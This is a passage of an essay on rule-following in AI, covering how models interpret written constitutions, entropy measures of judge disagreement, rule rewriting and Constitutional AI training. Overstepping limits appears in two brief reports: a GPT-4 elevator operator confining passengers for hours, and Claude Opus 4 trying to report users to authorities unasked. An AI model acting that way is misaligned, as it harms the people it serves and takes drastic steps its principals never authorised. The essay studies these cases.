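The model may still have been adding. A person who knows some sums by heart, estimates others and checks whether the last digit looks right is also using a bag of heuristics. If such a method gave the right answer to every problem below 1,000, it would compute addition over that range. How it would continue beyond that range is a separate question, and Nikankin and colleagues did not test longer numbers.

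More recent work shows that it is risky to predict how a model will continue a rule from its internal representations. Barman and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Feucht and colleagues from 2026, that found models often represent a number through its remainders, such as its last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. Barman and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple statistical tool could read the last digit of a sum from the internal activity of Llama-3.2-1B. The tool succeeded 12.7% of the time after the model had ordinary training on addition, barely better than guessing, and 84.8% of the time after the model was trained with extra information about numbers.

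The model's score on adding numbers one or two digits longer than those in its training rose from 0.10% to 26.65%, but its score on numbers three or four digits longer was 0.10%. Someone who looked only at the improvement might have concluded that the model had learned to add.

The skeptic's question applies again, on a smaller scale, to the names that researchers give to a model's internal parts. Wang and colleagues interpreted their "toxic persona" feature partly by reading a finite set of texts, the ones that activated it most strongly. Nikankin and colleagues said that a neuron implemented a pattern if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with the problems that fit the pattern, using a threshold of 0.6. They admit that they chose the patterns from categories that people find natural, and that the model's own categories may differ.

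The researchers give the example of a neuron that responds to most problems whose first number is even but stays inactive for 226 − 68. It could be an imperfect detector of even numbers, or a perfect detector of some unusual collection of numbers that has no name in English. Both descriptions fit its activity. They count its inactivity for 226 − 68 as a failure because they know from school that 226 is even and that the correct answer is 158.

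## Written rules for AI systems and the correction of their application

Researchers can say that a neuron fails when it does not activate on 226, because people already agree on which numbers are even. Developers often have no such agreement to rely on when they tell a model in prose how to behave. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system with a standing instruction to "respect privacy". A user asks it to identify the people behind some anonymous social media accounts using publicly available information. The information is public, but the account holders chose to hide their names. The instruction does not mention such a case, and sensible people could disagree about whether it forbids the search.

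A young reporter with the same assignment could ask her editor, and someone would soon tell her if she got it wrong. According to the reply from shared practice, words settle cases because people receive this kind of training and correction and largely agree in their judgments. For a written rule to settle cases for a model, something has to fill the role that training, correction and agreement fill for people.

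### What the developers' documents contain

In 2023, Anthropic wrote the first "constitution" for its Claude models as a list of separate principles. Some told the model to choose the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026), and others drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026, the company replaced the list with a long document that explains its reasons. It argued in the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that a model will use good judgment in new situations only if it understands why its developers want it to behave in certain ways.

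Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* compares two ways of guiding a model: clear rules and the model's own judgment. Clear rules make behavior predictable and violations easy to spot, and they do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But the people who write rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following rules rigidly where they do not serve their purpose can lead to poor results. Anthropic therefore generally prefers judgment. It thinks firm rules make most sense where mistakes would have severe consequences, where a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic now uses rigid rules only for a set of absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints.

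Explaining the reasons for a rule can help when it is unclear whether applying the rule would serve its purpose, as in the case of the driver with the bleeding passenger. If a model has learned that privacy matters because exposure can endanger people, it has some reason to refuse to unmask a dissident, and perhaps to help a woman find out who has been threatening her. But favoring judgment does not avoid the rule-following paradox, because the model must still determine what counts as endangering someone. A hard constraint does not avoid it either, because the model must still recognize which requests fall under it.

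Yuval Shany, whose comments appear in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that besides principles and reasons, the constitution contains definitions of terms, many examples of particular choices and a ranking of priorities. The Decoder adds that Anthropic uses the document to create synthetic training data. The model therefore learns the general rules partly from a finite set of examples, which it has to extend to new cases as it would any others.

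OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. As Kolt and colleagues describe the 2025 version, it requires models to comply with applicable law and ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that determines which to follow when two conflict. They think it still leaves hard questions about which value should come first, and they complain that the guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios. A ranking is useful once a model has recognized a conflict, but it does not help the model decide whether, for example, naming the owner of an anonymous account is a breach of privacy.

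### Measuring disagreement about a rule

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how much such principles leave open. They begin with an example in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. After a passenger told the operator about a deadly virus and a lockdown, a couple got in and wanted to go to the lobby. The model closed the doors and kept the couple inside. Sixteen hours later the doors were still shut and one of them was crying, though He and colleagues write that the model eventually let them out. The model treated imprisonment as a harm but the virus as a greater one.

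Something similar may have happened with a real product. One of Anthropic's early principles favored responses that were "less risky for humanity in the long run". In 2025 the company's researchers reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected seriously immoral conduct, although Anthropic had not explicitly asked it to. According to He and colleagues, the principle may have caused this behavior, but the link is difficult to establish.

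For their experiments they took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 5,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families served as judges. Each judge read a rule, a user's request and the chatbot's response, and then answered yes or no to whether the response complied. To express the judges' disagreement as a number, the researchers used entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of answers is divided:

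D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here y is a verdict, p(y) is the share of judges who gave it, and the sum covers both verdicts. D is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if one dissents, and 0.97 if they split three to two. An even split, which five judges cannot produce, would give 1.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most about a rule requiring a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed about it in 94% of conversations, and its average entropy was 0.81. They disagreed about a rule against torture and slavery in 24%.

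The 94% is probably partly due to most conversations having nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one, it is unclear whether the response has "clearly recognized" anyone's rights. He and colleagues may have made this problem worse by turning Anthropic's original principles, which were instructions for choosing the better of two responses, into requirements that a single response must meet. A judge can say which of two replies shows more respect for equality without deciding how much respect is enough. The figures therefore show how unclear the reworded rules are, and they may overstate the disagreement that arose when Anthropic used the originals in training.

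### Canons of interpretation as prompts

He and his colleagues also wrote 12 interpretive prompts for their judges, similar to the canons courts use and mostly adapted from *Reading Law* (2012), a handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The "narrow" prompt tells a judge to follow the ordinary meaning of the words and not to guess at a broader purpose, while the "broad" prompt tells it to do what best serves the rule's purpose. Another tells the judge to treat any list in a rule as complete, and another to assume that every word adds meaning.

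The researchers first used these prompts to find out how the models read a rule without instructions on interpretation. They selected the conversations in which the narrow and broad prompts led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which of the two matched its verdict without either prompt. On average, all five models leaned toward the broad reading, although most read a few rules narrowly, including one against offending non-Western cultural traditions. A model without interpretive instructions therefore still has an inductive bias about how to read rules, which its developers may never have chosen.

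They then selected the five rules on which the judges disagreed most and tried each of the 12 canons in turn, giving all five judges the same one each time.

| What the response must do | Entropy without a canon | Lowest with a canon | Highest with a canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
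| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Canons usually reduced disagreement, but none came close to removing it, and no single canon was best for every rule. Treating lists as complete worked best for the rules about equality and human control but hardly helped with the rule about caution. For the rule about humanity's benefit, most canons also created disagreement about conversations on which the judges had been unanimous.

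Entropy can rise when interpreters have fewer strategies to choose from. He and colleagues argue that it cannot, which would be a theoretical reason to expect improvement. But suppose that three of four permitted strategies favor conviction and one favors acquittal, which gives an entropy of 0.81. If a reform abolishes two of the three convicting strategies, one remains on each side and entropy rises to 1. The argument does hold if only one strategy remains and everyone applies it in the same way. However, the judges in this experiment had only one canon at a time and still disagreed, as Hart would have predicted, since a canon is a general rule that someone has to apply.

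### Rewriting the rules

Legislatures and government agencies can also amend an unclear text. To imitate this, He and colleagues had a small language model rewrite rules so that different readings would lead to the same verdict. This time a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each response 12 times, once under each canon, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the 12 verdicts. They chose the five rules with the highest average entropy and, for each, collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning that at least four of the 12 verdicts differed from the rest.

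They tried two methods of rewriting. In one, they showed the rewriting model three of the difficult conversations and had it propose ten new versions of the rule. They kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the improvement became negligible. In the other, they trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each new version:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

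Edit distance measures how many characters the model has changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term therefore discourages the model from replacing the rule with an entirely different one.

The best versions greatly reduced disagreement on the 5,000 test conversations, which the researchers had not used in rewriting.

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
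|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
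| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenting verdict out of 12 gives an entropy of 0.41. An average of 0.016 would therefore result if a single verdict differed in about 4% of conversations and all 12 agreed in the rest.

In the first three rows, the rewriting turned a duty to do something into a ban. This makes the judge's task much easier, because a pancake recipe plainly does not condone torture, whereas it is hard to say whether it "opposes" torture. But the ban also demands less. A chatbot that answered a question about a massacre in a flat, neutral tone would comply with the new rule and might well have broken the old one. (In their discussion He and colleagues describe this change the other way round, as if the ban had been the original.)

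Seven people compared the old and new texts, and for each version in the table most found no substantial change of meaning. They were less satisfied with the first method, which did not penalize large edits. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme that teaches good behavior, and judges can easily agree on whether a response contains one.

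In the human check, most people thought that "minimize overall threats to humanity" and its replacement meant much the same, yet the replacement cut the disagreement among the model's verdicts by more than nine-tenths. The model's verdicts evidently depended on differences in wording that people considered minor.

This also matters to lawyers, because some want to use language models to find out what a legal term ordinarily means. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal of this kind by Hoffman and Arbel, and suggest that developers could use the same tools to interpret key terms in their own specifications. They also cite work by Waldon, Purushothama and others on the shortcomings and opportunities of using models in law. A model can stand in for ordinary speakers only if it applies a word to the same cases as they do, and keeps doing so when someone rephrases the question. The effect of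 the rewriting suggests that models may not meet the second condition. He and colleagues did not test the first, because the seven people compared texts and never judged whether a response complied with a rule.

### What a clearer text can settle

In Yablon's terms, rewriting reduced the rules' causal indeterminacy, at least for one model reading them in 12 ways, but did not reduce their Kripkean indeterminacy. A skeptic might suggest that "condone" has always had an exception for people in elevators, so a response praising torture complies with the rule if the user is in one. If none of the 5,000 conversations took place in an elevator, every verdict fits both the ordinary rule and the skeptic's. The developer could add "including in elevators", but the skeptic could raise the same doubt about what "including" has meant until now.

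Agreement among judges cannot answer her because the formula for entropy includes the share of judges who gave each verdict but no term for the correct verdict. D is therefore 0 whether all the judges are right or all are wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge a practical form of this problem, that more consistent judgments may still depart from what the rule's author intended.

The experiments cannot even establish that a rule is causally determinate in every case. The theoretical goal is to find the text that minimizes the *greatest* disagreement in any possible conversation, but the experiments could only average disagreement over the conversations available. A rule with average disagreement near zero may still leave the judges sharply divided over a request that nobody has made yet.

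Kolt and colleagues' main proposal is that developers borrow rules and methods of interpretation from the law. They discuss ambiguity because a critic may object that the law is itself ambiguous, inconsistent and contested. They reply that every set of rules or instructions in natural language has these problems, including the ones developers use now. That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid ambiguity by choosing a company's specification over a statute. But the gap between 24% and 94% in the judges' disagreements suggests that some instructions are clearer than others.

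They also believe that courts have partial remedies, such as precedent, canons and rules about how to make rules. The ambiguity they describe is therefore causal indeterminacy, which comes in degrees and which better drafting or institutions can reduce. The rule-following paradox also affects every instruction, but it affects "uphold fairness" and "answer in English" equally, and precedent does not reduce it.

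### The frozen record

Barman and colleagues find that shared practice does not correct a model under test in the way it corrects a speaker. When a speaker applies a word to a new case, other people accept or correct her use, and they keep doing so for as long as she speaks the language. A model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which Barman and colleagues call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". People made those judgments before the test began, and nobody judges how the model would handle further cases. A high score therefore does not put the model in the speaker's position.

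They attribute to Kripke the view that an extension is correct *because* it survives a community's correction. Kripke avoided that claim, but their argument does not need it. People who have watched Jones add for years, and have corrected him when he forgot to carry, have good grounds for saying that he means addition, while a model's score on a fixed test gives weaker grounds for saying the same of the model.

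The comparison is still not quite fair, because it sets one moment in the model's history against a speaker's whole life. A child who sits an arithmetic exam also faces fixed questions and an answer key, and nobody corrects her until she has finished. Her exam belongs to a practice because of the lessons before it and the corrections after it. Similarly, Kolt and colleagues describe how developers use feedback from people and other models to evaluate a system's outputs during training, compare them with a written specification, and adjust the system repeatedly. Developers can also collect a released model's mistakes and train the next version on them. A model therefore undergoes continuing correction over several versions, and Barman and colleagues' contrast applies more to testing than to models in general.

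Correcting a deployed model differs from correcting a person because the model's weights usually stay fixed between rounds of training. If a user objects that the model should not have unmasked an account, it may apologize and behave differently for the rest of the conversation, but it will probably do the same for the next user unless the developer includes the objection in later training. An editor may have to correct the young reporter twice, but does not have to repeat the correction for every reader.

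A correction can also teach a model more or less than the developer intended, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. If the developer trains the model on 500 refusals to identify the owners of anonymous accounts, those examples fit the rule "do not expose people who have chosen to stay anonymous", but they also fit "refuse questions about social media". The developer has to test the model to find out which rule it learned, whereas the reporter would know at once which one her editor meant, because she shares his sense of what was wrong with her story.

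Retraining would not satisfy Kripke's skeptic, since each round adds only a finite number of cases. But the same objection applies to the corrections people receive from parents, teachers and editors. Anyone who thinks that continuing correction entitles us to say that a person follows a rule should therefore give it some weight for a model too. Barman and colleagues add that a practice determines which extension of a rule counts as correct without showing what capacity produces it. They are right, and retraining does not change this, because a developer can correct a model until it gives the right answers and still not know how it arrives at them.

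### Who does the correcting

AI models do some of the correcting themselves. He and colleagues summarize Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model responds to harmful requests, and a copy of it criticizes each response using a randomly chosen principle. The model revises its response, and after several rounds the developers train a new model on the revisions. The new model then writes pairs of responses, and another model (or the same one) judges which response in each pair better fits a randomly chosen principle. The developers use these judgments as rewards in further training. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude models have also helped write the principles.

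If the pupil in section 185 had marked his own exercises, he would have marked 1004 correct. A model and its copy share an inductive bias in the same way, so the copy is likely to miss the mistakes that the model makes in unforeseen cases. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the copy learned "privacy" and "harm" from a vast amount of writing in which people apply those words, argue about them and correct each other, rather than from the constitution. That writing is a finite but very rich record of human practice, and it probably influences how the model will interpret a word in a new case more than the constitution does.

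The verdicts from the panel of five judges support this. Models with different training often reached different verdicts on the same response under the same rule. He and colleagues infer that developers who used a different model as the critic might get a system that behaves quite differently under an identical constitution. They did not train any systems to check this, but if they are right, two companies could adopt the same text and in effect give their models different rules.

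*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) describes a program that continues a series of datasets without anyone correcting its output. The program summarizes each dataset by features such as size, spread and clustering, then looks for a new dataset that continues the trend in these features while still resembling the earlier ones. The paper cites Wittgenstein on practice and correction as its inspiration, but the program selects the next dataset through an inductive bias its designers built in, a preference for steady trends and family resemblance. The method is therefore another way of extending a frozen record, and it has little bearing on whether correction can keep a model following a rule.

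Courts offer a better comparison. Kolt and colleagues observe that legal rules become more complete over time because judges resolve real disputes about their meaning. Judges usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. Kolt and colleagues add that courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to guide anyone, while developers have no comparable procedure for a principle such as "choose the response that is most worthwhile". Some researchers already collect past decisions for models to consult. A collection like this would help with the anonymous accounts if it contained a similar case. Otherwise, someone would have to decide, and a court can do that because it is still sitting when the new case arrives.

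At present the developer usually decides what an AI system's written rules require. Kolt and colleagues object that companies write these texts and choose their principles with little outside scrutiny. Arulanantham has a similar doubt about judges, questioning whether the public ever agreed to live under a culture that grew up among them. To get public input, Anthropic ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project in which about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements for a constitution and cast over 38,000 votes. One participant proposed that AI should always be "intensely honest", and another that it should always take people's feelings into account. A vote can put either or both statements into the constitution, but someone still has to decide what the model should say when a user asks whether the bad poem he wrote for his wife's funeral is any good.
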